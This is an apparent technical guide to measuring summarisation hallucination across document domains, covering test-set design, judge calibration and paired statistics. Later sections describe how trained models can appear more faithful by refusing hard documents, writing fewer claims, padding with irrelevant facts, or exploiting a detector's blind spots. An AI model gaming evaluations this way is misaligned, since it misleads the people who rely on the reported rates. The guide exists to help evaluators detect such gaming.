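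Asking the model to focus on a particular part of the input worked moderately well for the beginning and the end but was unreliable for the middle. On medical papers, telling it to focus on the beginning improved results for the middle more than telling it to focus on the middle did.

Preference training is another reason to test long documents. The Reddit posts in TL;DR are short, so training a model on preferences between summaries of them gives it no examples of the errors that come from merging distant passages. A test on short documents would miss this weakness, even if the documents were of a new kind.

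### Building a private test set

A public leaderboard can't include a company's own documents, so the company needs a small test of its own. For example, a pump manufacturer might want to summarise internal memos, test reports and maintenance manuals.

The manufacturer should list the documents its staff would have summarised over, say, the past three months, and sample from that list at random. If it asks engineers to suggest documents instead, they will probably remember the unusual ones. It should leave out anything published, including manuals on its website, and anything staff have pasted into the model being tested. It should take no more than one or two documents from any project, because ten reports on the same pump will repeat the same facts and tend to produce the same errors.

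A purely random sample might contain hardly any manuals. The manufacturer can fix this by sampling equal numbers of each document type, as long as it then weights the results by how common each type is. In this invented example, it tests 80 of each.

| Document | Share of real use | Summaries with a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memos | 70% | 4 of 80 | 5% |
| Test reports | 25% | 10 of 80 | 12.5% |
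| Manuals | 5% | 24 of 80 | 30% |

In total, 38 of the 240 summaries (15.8%) contained hallucinations. That overstates the rate staff would see, because manuals make up a third of the test but only a twentieth of the work. Weighting the rate for each document type by its share of real use gives 8.1%. The maintenance team mostly reads manuals, so it should expect a rate of about 30%.

To find out why the model does so badly on manuals, the manufacturer could have it summarise a single chapter of each manual as well as the whole manual. If the rate per claim is 4% for whole manuals and 1% for chapters, length is probably the main cause. If it is 4% for both, the cause is more likely to be the technical content or the layout. Where a manual's chapters don't depend on each other, the manufacturer could also move one from the beginning to the middle and see whether the model makes more mistakes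 about it. The summaries should come from the system the staff will use, with the same prompt and the same method of splitting long files.

All of this measures how well the model does on the manufacturer's documents. To find out whether the benefit of preference training carried over to them, testers also need source-domain documents and the version of the model from just before that training. That version is available for some open models but almost never for commercial ones.

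The set will lose its value if the manufacturer keeps using it to improve the system. Each time somebody rewrites the prompt after reading the failures, the prompt fits those 240 documents a little better. A safer approach is to divide the documents by project at the start into a working half and a sealed half. Staff can read the working half and adjust the prompt as often as they like. They use the sealed half only before a real decision, such as whether to switch models, and record each use. If the rate has fallen to 4% on the working half but is 9% on the sealed half, much of the apparent improvement was probably specific to the working documents.

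After a year or so the manufacturer will need new documents, because its products will have changed and the model's developer may have seen the old ones. Before retiring the old set, it should run the same model on both sets, with the same prompt and judge, to find out how much of any change in the hallucination rate comes from the documents.

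## Checking the judge on each kind of document

The pump manufacturer's test gave hallucination rates of 5% for memos and 30% for manuals. If an automatic judge had checked those summaries, its errors could have caused some of the difference. Developers train such judges on particular kinds of text, often short passages from news or Wikipedia, so the manuals may be as unfamiliar to the judge as to the summariser.

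### How the judges work

#### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how likely the premise is to entail the hypothesis, contradict it or do neither. When the model is used as a judge, the premise comes from the document and the hypothesis from the summary.

Most documents are far longer than the texts an NLI judge is trained on. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) reports that premises in widely used training sets average 16 to 80 tokens, while documents in its benchmark average 2,566. SummaC avoids this mismatch by comparing each summary sentence with every document sentence and keeping the highest score for each summary sentence.

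That works badly when a summary sentence combines facts from several places. One sentence in their study covered both Lufthansa's new legal challenge to a pilots' strike and the possible cancellation of more than 1,000 flights. Its best score against any sentence of the article was 0.61. When they split it in two, the legal challenge scored 7.81, while the number of flights, which the article did not support, scored only 1.74. Their own judge, InFusE, builds a premise by adding document sentences one at a time, most relevant first, until the model's "neither" probability stops falling.

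#### Question-answering metrics

A metric such as QAFactEval picks a phrase from the summary, for example "Tuesday" in the unfaithful summary of the Eiffel Tower story. It then generates a question that the phrase answers: "When will the tower probably reopen?" A second model answers the question from the document, and the metric compares the two answers. The document gives Thursday, so the summary gets a lower score. *HALT-RAG* (2025) reports that early metrics of this kind matched human judgements better than simple word overlap did.

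Any of these steps can fail on a new kind of document. If the answering model can't read a table of torque settings, it will return the wrong number, which will lower the score of a faithful summary.

#### Trained detectors

A trained detector learns from summaries or other texts that people or another model labelled as supported or unsupported. According to *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), TrueTeacher's developers had a large language model label examples and then trained a smaller detector on them. The detector can inherit the larger model's mistakes.

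HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard, is also of this kind, and its open version has only 110 million parameters. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) disclose in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that HHEM's training data included part of RAGTruth, a collection of language-model outputs with human labels. Vectara keeps the rest of the training data confidential, so an evaluator can't check which kinds of document HHEM was trained on.

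#### Prompted language models

The evaluator can also give a general-purpose model the document and the summary and instruct it to look for unsupported statements. Some prompts cover the whole summary, and others cover a list of claims taken from it.

A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on the wording of its prompt. Tamber and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a judge catches and the share of faithful summaries it passes. On summaries of meetings, Qwen-2.5 72B scored 68.8% with one prompt and 83.4% with another. A prompted model also contains facts from its training, so it may pass a claim that is not in the document because the claim is true.

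### How a judge can create a gap

Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated summaries that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of faithful summaries that it passes. Suppose a model's true hallucination rate is 2% on both news and technical reports, and the judge's sensitivity is 70% on both. Its specificity is 98% on news but only 90% on the reports, perhaps because it fails to match an abbreviation in the summary with the full term in the document. For 1,000 summaries of each kind:

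| | News | Technical reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated summaries | 20 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 14 | 14 |
| Faithful summaries | 980 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 20 | 98 |
| Observed hallucination rate | 3.4% | 11.2% |

The evaluator would report a generalisation gap of nearly 8 points when there was none. Seven in every eight flags on the technical reports are false.

Judge errors can also hide a real gap. If the judge's specificity stayed at 98% on the reports but its sensitivity dropped to 32%, the observed rate would be 3.8% when the true rate was 6%. The model would hallucinate three times as often on the reports as on news, yet the observed rates would be almost equal.

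#### Recovering the true rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat{\pi}=\frac{p+s_p-1}{s_e+s_p-1}$$

- $\hat{\pi}$ is the estimated true hallucination rate.
- $p$ is the share of summaries that the judge flags.
- $s_e$ is the judge's sensitivity and $s_p$ its specificity.

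*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the formula follows from counting the flags. Each flag marks either a real hallucination or a faithful summary flagged by mistake, so $p = s_e\pi + (1-s_p)(1-\pi)$, and solving for $\pi$ gives the formula. For the technical reports, the numerator is 0.112 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.012 and the denominator is 0.70 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.60, so the estimated hallucination rate is 2%.

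An evaluator who had measured specificity only on news would put 0.98 into the formula instead of 0.90 and get 13.5%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 11.2%. Using a sensitivity measured in another domain can cause similar errors, so the evaluator has to estimate both values in each domain.

Papers differ on what counts as a positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to estimate how many answers are correct, so what it calls sensitivity is called specificity here, and vice versa.

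They also show that the correction can still work when the human-labelled examples differ from the test set, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether the output is right, and not on its subject or on which model wrote it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on a similar assumption. It estimated GPT-5.4's sensitivity (87.1%) and specificity (96.8%) from 164 labelled pairs of items from peer reviews and applied them to 65,704 pairs. That may be reasonable within one kind of text, but a test across domains can't assume that the judge's error rates stay the same, because they may change with the domain.

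#### Differences between models

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the assumption on exam questions and measured judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The table gives J for two judges marking the answers of two models.

| Judge | Subject | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
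|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Maths | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Maths | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges marked biology less accurately than maths, and in biology they were much less accurate on Gemma 3's answers. In one of the two subjects, applying the same correction to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The judges were marking exam answers, but the same problem could arise with a summariser before and after preference training, because those are also two different models. Each of the four rates in a cross-domain test ($S_0$, $S_1$, $T_0$ and $T_1$) therefore needs its own estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

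The correction formula also divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. When J is 0.09, a one-point error in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 11 points.

#### When the judge flags nothing

The formula can't correct a judge's reported rate of 0%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on judges of customer-transaction agents, argues that without human labels, a reported 0% doesn't put any limit on the true rate. Suppose a judge flags none of 1,000 summaries. If human labels show that it catches 20% of hallucinations, the true rate is probably below about 1.5%. If it catches only 2%, the rate could be as high as 15%.

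### What tests of judges have found

#### Entailment judges on longer documents

Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini tested entailment judges on summaries that people had already labelled. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance, as a percentage, that a judge scores a randomly chosen faithful summary above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing would score 50. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the evaluator's threshold, so choosing a different threshold can't improve the score of a judge near 50.

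| Documents | Whole document as premise | SummaC without extra training | InFusE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news (XSum) | 72.8 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 64.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 |
| Government reports | 79.2 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| Scientific papers (ArXiv) | 62.8 | 69.4 | 71.4 |
| Chemistry papers | 50.2 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Meetings | 37.1 | 48.2 | 52.2 |
| Groups of news articles | 44.8 | 50.2 | 53.2 |

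All three judges performed close to chance on chemistry papers, and none was reliable on meetings. The researchers blame unfamiliar vocabulary and genre. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the judges did best on government reports, which are several times longer than single news articles. A familiar subject doesn't guarantee a good result either. The judges could barely tell faithful summaries of groups of news articles from unfaithful ones, possibly because the articles in a group repeat each other.

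The five kinds of document outside single-article news have only 563 labelled summaries between them, so small differences in the table mean little.

A version of SummaC with an extra layer, trained on part of the data for FactCC, did worse than the plain version on government reports (65.3 against 79.4). Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini conclude that the trained version doesn't generalise well. Ye and colleagues used SummaC as one of their two metrics for labelling preference pairs. Their method might produce unreliable pairs on chemistry papers.

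#### Detectors and prompted models in 2025

Tamber and colleagues ran a wider range of judges on four labelled datasets. This selection of their results shows balanced accuracy when each judge assessed the whole summary.

| Judge | News, older summarisers | RAGTruth summaries | Meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| AlignScore, larger version | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
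| MiniCheck, 7-billion version | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason first | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |

Excluding FaithBench, MiniCheck and GPT-4o varied by less than 5 points between datasets, while AlignScore was 20 points lower on RAGTruth than on the older news summaries. Most of the gains that Ye and colleagues and Choi and colleagues reported were measured with AlignScore. Those gains were on news and Reddit posts with mostly older models, where AlignScore may be more reliable.

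HHEM did worse on RAGTruth than on the news summaries, even though its developers trained it on another part of RAGTruth, so training a judge on similar data evidently doesn't guarantee that it will judge well.

These comparisons change the summariser as well as the document. BART and similar models wrote the news summaries, while chat models wrote most of the others and may make subtler errors. A careful test would have the same model summarise every kind of document.

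HHEM's results also depend on the task. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, tested it on HaluEval, a benchmark with hallucinations written by ChatGPT. On question answering, its sensitivity was 67.2% and its specificity 86.6%. On summaries, these fell to 32.2% and 79.4%, giving a J of only 0.12. The researchers attribute the drop to scoring each summary as a unit, because one false statement among several true ones barely lowered the score. Adding a segment-by-segment check raised sensitivity to 54.4% but cut specificity to 69.0%. This is a small preprint about planted errors, so an evaluator shouldn't use its figures in the correction formula for real summaries.

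#### Older and later news

In the TempoSum experiment, Cheang and colleagues compared two metrics with their own labels using Spearman correlation, where 1 means a metric ranked the summaries just as people did and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

| Articles | FactCC | QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|
| BBC, 2010–2017 | −0.03 | 0.406 |
| BBC, 2020–2022 | 0.138 | 0.317 |
| CNN, 2012–2015 | 0.219 | 0.303 |
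| CNN, 2020–2022 | 0.235 | 0.377 |

The metrics' correlations are weak on older articles as well as later ones, and three of the four are higher on later articles. The figures therefore give little sign that the metrics got worse over time, although Cheang and colleagues present them as a warning about later articles.

The CNN correlations may make the metrics look worse than they are, because a correlation with yes-or-no labels can't get very high when one answer is rare. About 8% of PEGASUS's summaries of the older CNN articles contain hallucinations. At that rate, even a metric that scored every hallucinated summary below every faithful one would reach a correlation of only about 0.47. Sensitivity and specificity are easier to interpret, and the correction requires them.

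### Accuracy on deliberately hard cases

All the judges in the 2025 comparison did badly on FaithBench, which Bao and colleagues built from summaries on which detectors disagreed. They ran five detectors (True-NLI, TrueTeacher, HHEM-2.1-Open, and prompted versions of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) on summaries by ten language models. They then ranked the source passages by how many of their ten summaries the detectors disagreed on, and kept the top 115, each with at least seven such summaries. After they removed unsuitable passages, 66 remained, with 660 summaries.

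Some of the source passages were designed to mislead language models. One put a sentence about the song "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure next to a sentence about James Taylor's album of the same name, and GPT-4o's summary wrongly placed the song on the album.

To test twelve detectors, Bao and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if the worst label that human annotators gave it was unwanted or questionable, but not if it was benign. The detectors' balanced accuracies ranged from 44.9% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 57.7% (GPT-4 Turbo). Tamber and colleagues got slightly higher figures from a larger version of the dataset, partly because they left out the questionable and benign cases.

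The way the summaries were chosen makes a low balanced accuracy almost inevitable, so a figure near 50% does not mean that detectors are useless. When five judges split three to two over a summary, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on such summaries must lie between 40% and 60%, however good they are on everything else.

Many ordinary summaries are easy to judge. If a judge is right on 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, and one summary in ten is hard, it is right 91% of the time overall. FaithBench is useful for comparing judges on difficult summaries, though the comparison is a little unfair to the judges that helped select those summaries. Its figures don't give a judge's sensitivity and specificity on ordinary documents.

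However, the hard cases may matter more for a heavily trained summariser than you would expect from their number. If preference training removes the obvious hallucinations, judges will miss a larger share of those that remain.

### Giving the judge labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues tried to improve on these results with FaithJudge. Before the judge assesses a summary, FaithJudge gives it other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. On FaithBench, these were the nine other summaries of each passage. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy reached 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best judge without such examples.

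| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted hallucination | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign hallucination | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Faithful | 203 | 27 (13%) |

A strict definition counts benign hallucinations because the document doesn't support them. FaithJudge misses most of these, so its sensitivity under that definition depends on how often a model adds true background facts. A model may add more of them when summarising documents about famous subjects than when summarising internal memos.

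The labelled examples mainly help the judge catch more hallucinations. As Tamber and colleagues supplied more examples, the judge's sensitivity rose clearly and its specificity fell slightly.

This limits FaithJudge's use on unfamiliar documents, because a hospital's notes, for example, don't come with labelled summaries. If the hospital wanted to test a summariser on 500 notes, labelling even three other summaries of each would take 1,500 readings, while checking the 500 test summaries directly would take only 500 and need no judge.

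The method makes more sense for a set of documents that the hospital will use repeatedly. Staff could label several models' summaries of 50 notes once, then use those labels to judge each new version of the summariser. The examples should come from a mixture of models. If they all come from the version before preference training, the judge may find that version's typical errors but miss the ones that training introduced.

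### Training and testing with the same metric

A developer who labels preference pairs with a detector shouldn't also use it to count hallucinations, because the summariser may have learned which errors the detector misses.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of invented names but only 30% of wrong relationships, such as a mistake about who sued whom. Suppose also, for simplicity, that no summary contains both kinds of error and that the detector never flags a faithful summary.

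| | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an invented name | 10% | 2% |
| Summaries with a wrong relationship | 10% | 14% |
| True hallucination rate | 20% | 16% |
| Rate reported by the detector | 12% | 6% |

The reported rate halves, but the true rate falls by only a fifth. The detector's sensitivity has dropped from 60% to 37.5% because most of the remaining errors are the kind it misses. Correcting the new model's reported rate with the old sensitivity would give 10%, which is far too low. The only way to discover the drop in sensitivity is to have people label the new model's summaries.

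Different metrics can share blind spots, and the related metrics that Ye and colleagues used may do so. Two judges may share a training dataset, a base model or a source of labels. For instance, GPT-4 generated training examples for MiniCheck, so MiniCheck is not a fully independent test of a summariser trained on GPT-4's preferences.

A judge's training data can also overlap with the test documents. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini's entailment model was trained on VitaminC, a dataset made from Wikipedia sentences. VitaminC supplied about 11% of the passages in Vectara's old leaderboard, so that model would have had an advantage there.

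The preference-training studies don't appear to report how their judges' sensitivity changed after training, so it is hard to say how large this effect usually is. It could easily differ between domains. On news, the detector might catch most errors and so make the summariser actually more faithful, while on court rulings most errors might be about relationships that the detector misses.

### A procedure for checking the judge

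1. **Write down what counts as a hallucination.** Annotators need a rule for cases such as "almost 3 hours" where the document gives 2 hours 45 minutes, or "Joe Biden" where it gives only "President Biden". The same rule should apply in every domain.

2. **Draw a random sample of summaries from each domain and each version of the model.** The annotators should see the document and the summary, but not the judge's verdict or the name of the model.

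3. **Have two people label each summary independently, then measure how well they agree in each domain.** Raw agreement is misleading when hallucinations are rare. Two people who each flag a random 5% of summaries will agree on about 90% of them. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. FaithBench's annotators, most of them specialists, scored as low as 0 in the first round. After discussing their disagreements, they reached 0.75 on clear cases but only 0.58 when questionable ones were a separate category. If agreement is much lower on technical reports than on news, the evaluator probably needs engineers to label the reports.

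4. **Calculate sensitivity, specificity and J for each combination of model and domain, and correct each rate separately.** The formula requires a judge that does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If J is close to 0 in one domain, the evaluator should use the human labels alone there.

5. **Repeat the correction with an unrelated second judge.** It should have different training data and work in a different way, and the developer should not have used it to make preference pairs. The two corrected rates should be close. If they aren't, the evaluator should read the summaries on which the judges disagree.

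Judges are more useful as separate checks than as a majority vote, which is not a substitute for step 5. Tamber and colleagues found that votes among three or four models were about 80% accurate on FaithBench, compared with 84% for o3-mini alone.

#### When hallucinations are rare

A random sample is inefficient if the true hallucination rate is low. At a rate of 2%, 200 technical reports would yield about four hallucinated summaries, far too few to estimate sensitivity. Errors in estimating specificity matter even more, because nearly all the summaries are faithful. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 100 faithful summaries, its real false-flag rate could plausibly be between 5.5% and 17.4%. With the observed rate of 11.2% and a sensitivity of 70%, the corrected rate could be anything from 0% to about 9%.

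Sampling flagged and unflagged summaries separately is often better. Suppose the judge flags 112 of the 1,000 summaries of technical reports. The annotators read all 112 and find 14 real hallucinations, then read a random 200 of the other 888 and find one more. At that rate, the 888 would contain about four, for a total of about 18, or 1.8%. Allowing for chance in the sample of 200, the hallucination rate for these reports is roughly between 1.5% and 3.9%. This method takes 312 readings per annotator and doesn't require a separate estimate of the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

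The evaluator can also start from the hallucination rate that people find in a random sample and use the judge only to adjust it. If people find hallucinations in 3% of the sample, and the judge flags 12% of the sample but 11.2% of the full set, the sample was probably slightly worse than average, so the estimate should be slightly below 3%. Fiedler found that PPI++, a method of this kind, performed better than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the judge was poor. It needs human labels for every model the evaluator compares, but those labels are necessary after preference training anyway.

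## Calculating and reporting the result

Once people have labelled the summaries, or the evaluator has corrected the judge's counts, the rest is mostly arithmetic. But a difference between two hallucination rates may be due to chance, and a real fall in the rate may have causes other than better summaries.

### A worked evaluation

Suppose a firm of building surveyors wants to summarise its survey reports with an open model. The developer gave the model preference training on Reddit posts and also released the version from just before that training. The firm takes 400 unseen Reddit posts and 400 of its own unpublished reports, and both versions summarise all 800 documents. Staff mark every hallucination without knowing which version wrote each summary. This example and its results are invented.

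| Documents | Before preference training | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 96 of 400, 24% (20.1–28.4%) | 40 of 400, 10% (7.4–13.3%) | 14 points |
| Survey reports | 120 of 400, 30% (25.7–34.7%) | 96 of 400, 24% (20.1–28.4%) | 6 points |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method. If the firm repeated the test many times with new random samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

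The generalisation gap is 14 points (24% minus 10%), with an interval from 8.9 to 19.1, so the 10% rate does not hold on survey reports. The firm can expect a hallucination in about one in four summaries of these reports. The retained reduction is 6 ÷ 14, or 43%, so preference training seems to have helped on survey reports, but less than on Reddit posts.

### Why both versions should summarise the same documents

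Some documents are hard for any model. Having both versions summarise the same reports prevents one from looking worse only because it got more of the hard ones. It also lets the firm compare the two versions report by report.

| | After: hallucination | After: none |
|---|---|---|
| **Before: hallucination** | 66 | 54 |
| **Before: none** | 30 | 250 |

The 316 reports on which both versions failed or both succeeded don't favour either version. Of the other 84, preference training fixed 54 and spoiled 30. McNemar's exact test assumes that each of those 84 was equally likely to be fixed or spoiled, in which case a split at least as uneven as 54 to 30 would occur about 1% of the time.

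The confidence interval for the fall uses the same two numbers. With $b$ reports fixed, $c$ spoiled and $n$ in total, it is approximately:

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

For the survey reports, this gives a fall of between 1.5 and 10.5 points. If the firm treated the two rates as coming from separate samples rather than paired ones, the interval would run from −0.1 to 12.1, and the firm could not rule out that training had made no difference. For the Reddit posts, training fixed 68 summaries and spoiled 12, which gives a fall of between 9.8 and 18.2 points.

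The retained reduction is much less certain because it is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. Fieller's method for ratios gives an interval from 11% to 83%. The difference between the two falls is easier to interpret. The fall was 8 points smaller on the reports, with an interval from 1.9 to 14.1, so some of the benefit probably did not carry over.

The evaluator can also get these intervals with a paired bootstrap. The evaluator draws 400 posts and 400 reports at random from the originals, allowing repeats and keeping the two summaries of each document together, then recalculates the result. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If several reports cover the same building, the evaluator should draw buildings instead of reports, because those reports are likely to produce the same errors.

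Published gains can look much weaker after this kind of analysis. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one base model with five published methods for reducing false statements about the world. They used McNemar's exact test for short answers and the paired bootstrap for long ones. Apart from two results on long answers, no method was significantly better than the base model on any of four datasets. The experiment did not test summaries.

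They also used Holm's correction to account for making many comparisons. If a firm tests six kinds of document at the usual 5% threshold and nothing has changed, it has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With six tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05 ÷ 6, the next below 0.05 ÷ 5, and so on until one fails.

### How many documents to test

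A test with no hallucinations does not show that the rate is zero. A model with a true rate of 2% would produce 150 faithful summaries in a row about 5% of the time, so finding none in 150 is still consistent with a rate of about 2%. When a test finds no hallucinations, dividing 3 by the number of summaries gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 summaries with no hallucinations.

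Comparing two low rates takes far more. Suppose the evaluator wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% threshold. If each version summarises different documents, the number of summaries per version is roughly:

$$n = 7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true hallucination rates. The paired column in the next table assumes that half of the better version's failures are on documents where the other version also fails.

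| Rates to tell apart | Summaries per version, different documents | Documents, both versions on the same ones |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 155 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 310 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 | 780 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,320 | 1,570 |

Detecting a fall in the hallucination rate from 2% to 1% takes more than ten times as many documents as detecting a fall from 20% to 10%, and few organisations can check that many summaries by hand. If both versions have rates of a few per cent, a test of 150 documents usually won't show which is better, and the evaluator should report the interval without claiming that either version is better.

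### How firm is the CLIFF result?

These methods weaken one of the more striking results about new documents. Cheang and colleagues tested CLIFF, a contrastive training method, on news about changed facts and found that it raised PEGASUS's hallucination rate on later CNN articles from 10.24% to 18.11%.

Those percentages match 13 and 23 summaries out of 127. The researchers labelled 150 so, judging from the arithmetic, they apparently left out those on which their two readers disagreed.

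A rise from 13 to 23 out of 127 is 7.9 percentage points, with an unpaired 95% interval of about −0.7 to 16.4, so the data are compatible with no change. Readers also disagreed on about 23 summaries for each model, while the models differed by only 10 summaries. Depending on how a third reader had settled those disputes, the rise could have vanished or grown considerably.

A paired comparison might settle the question, but it requires the number of articles on which both models failed, which the published percentages don't include. McNemar's exact test would find a significant rise if and only if CLIFF also failed on at least 8 of the 13 articles where PEGASUS failed.

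So it is reasonable to conclude that CLIFF showed no benefit on later CNN articles and may have made their summaries less faithful, though the evidence is too weak to say that it did. The interval leaves almost no room for an improvement, since the largest fall it includes is 0.7 points.

The other results vary in strength. CLIFF did lower the hallucination rate on later BBC articles, by between 6.4 and 32.5 points. ENT, the copying method, raised the rate on later CNN articles by between 20.7 and 40.8 points, so the broader warning that a faithfulness method can fail on later news doesn't depend on CLIFF.

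### Lower rates without better summaries

#### Refusing difficult documents

A model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing to summarise hard documents, even if its summaries don't improve. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 documents are hard, and a model hallucinates on 40% of those and 5% of the other 800, for an overall rate of 12%. If preference training teaches it to refuse half of the hard documents and changes nothing else, the rate among the 900 summaries it still writes falls to 8.9%.

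Evaluators count refusals in different ways, and some common ways overstate the model's performance. One is to leave refusals out, as Vectara does. Amatya and colleagues found that a published model trained with the KnowRL method refused most questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its score rose from 2.00 to 5.71, which they attribute to leaving refusals out.

Other researchers count a refusal as a success. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, score a long answer as correct if it contains no unsupported claims, even if it is a refusal that makes no claims. They also found that their models became more cautious before they became more accurate. During the first 40 steps of training on trivia questions, one model's hallucination rate fell steeply while its share of correct answers barely rose.

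The first check is the answer rate, the share of documents that the model summarised. Vectara listed only models with an answer rate of at least 95% in its top 25, which limits the effect of skipped documents on the hallucination rate but doesn't remove it. A model with a 95% answer rate and a 3% hallucination rate might have scored from 2.9% to 7.9% if it had summarised everything.

The evaluator should also compare the two versions on the documents that both summarised. In the example above, both would have a hallucination rate of 8.9% on those 900 documents, so the apparent improvement disappears. The share of all documents that received a faithful summary fell from 88% to 82%.

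#### Writing less

A summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an unsupported one. Wang and colleagues' results on the public half of FACTS Grounding show how large this effect can be. After reinforcement learning, the share of responses with every claim supported rose from 35.0% to 82.3% for the model MiMo-7B. The average number of claims per response fell from 14.2 to 6.2, and the share of claims that were supported rose from 85.2% to 95.4%.

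The remaining claims were more reliable, so brevity can't explain the whole gain. But the average response went from about 12 supported claims to about 6, so a reader got about half as much reliable information. The measured gain may also be too high, because the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied the training rewards and judged the final test.

The surveyors can run the same check on their own results. Before reading any summaries, they list the key points that each document's summary needs to include. They then count the claims in each summary.

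| | Claims | Hallucinated claims | Rate per claim | Key points included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, before | 2,000 | 110 | 5.5% | 64% |
| Reddit posts, after | 2,000 | 44 | 2.2% | 66% |
| Survey reports, before | 3,200 | 160 | 5.0% | 71% |
| Survey reports, after | 2,400 | 118 | 4.9% | 58% |

Measured per claim, the retained reduction is under 3%, compared with 43% measured per summary. Claims in the summaries of Reddit posts became much more reliable, but claims in the summaries of survey reports were as unreliable as before. The share of survey summaries with a hallucination fell because they averaged six claims instead of eight. These shorter summaries also leave out more of what the surveyors need.

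*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) scores summaries separately for faithfulness (the share of correct sentences), completeness (the share of key facts included) and conciseness (the share of sentences related to the key facts). In one of its preference pairs, the preferred summary scored 100% for faithfulness and the rejected one 25%, but both scored 60% for completeness. Training on a pair like that doesn't reward the model for becoming more faithful by leaving things out.

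A model can lower its hallucination rate per claim by adding safe but irrelevant facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a model rewarded only for the accuracy of its facts. A judge preferred its answers to the base model's only 43.5% of the time, apparently because some of the facts were irrelevant. When the reward also included relevance, the figure rose to 54.4%, and the share of correct facts was still 23.1 points higher than the base model's. Amatya and colleagues saw similar padding in one method they reproduced, where 36% of the biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant to the prompt.

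#### Copying sentences

Copying from the document reduces hallucination because there is less rewording to get wrong. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) had people check summary sentences from several models, excluding exact copies and fragments of source sentences. When the BERTSum model was trained on CNN/DailyMail, 39% of the three-word sequences in its checked sentences were new, and people judged the sentences faithful 95% of the time. When it was trained on XSum, nearly 98% of the sequences were new, and people judged the sentences faithful only 61% of the time.

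The amount of copying doesn't fully determine a model's score. Among the models trained on CNN/DailyMail, the older pointer-generator model copied more than BERTSum but scored only 70%.

An evaluator can measure copying with coverage, the share of the summary's words that lie in fragments copied from the document. A ten-word summary with one copied fragment of five words and another of three has a coverage of 80%.

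In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) used coverage to compare models at equal levels of copying. They sorted a training set of news headlines into four groups by coverage and trained a separate BART model on each. Those four models had no special training for faithfulness, so they show how faithful a summariser becomes just by copying more. People then judged the summaries of 200 articles.

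Of the four models, the one that copied least had a coverage of 50% and a faithfulness score of 72%, while the one that copied most had a coverage of 87% and a score of 89%. The next table compares other systems with this control. The values in the control column are estimated by linear interpolation between the four models' scores.

| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control at the same coverage | Difference |
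|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation, which drops poorly fitting training examples | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
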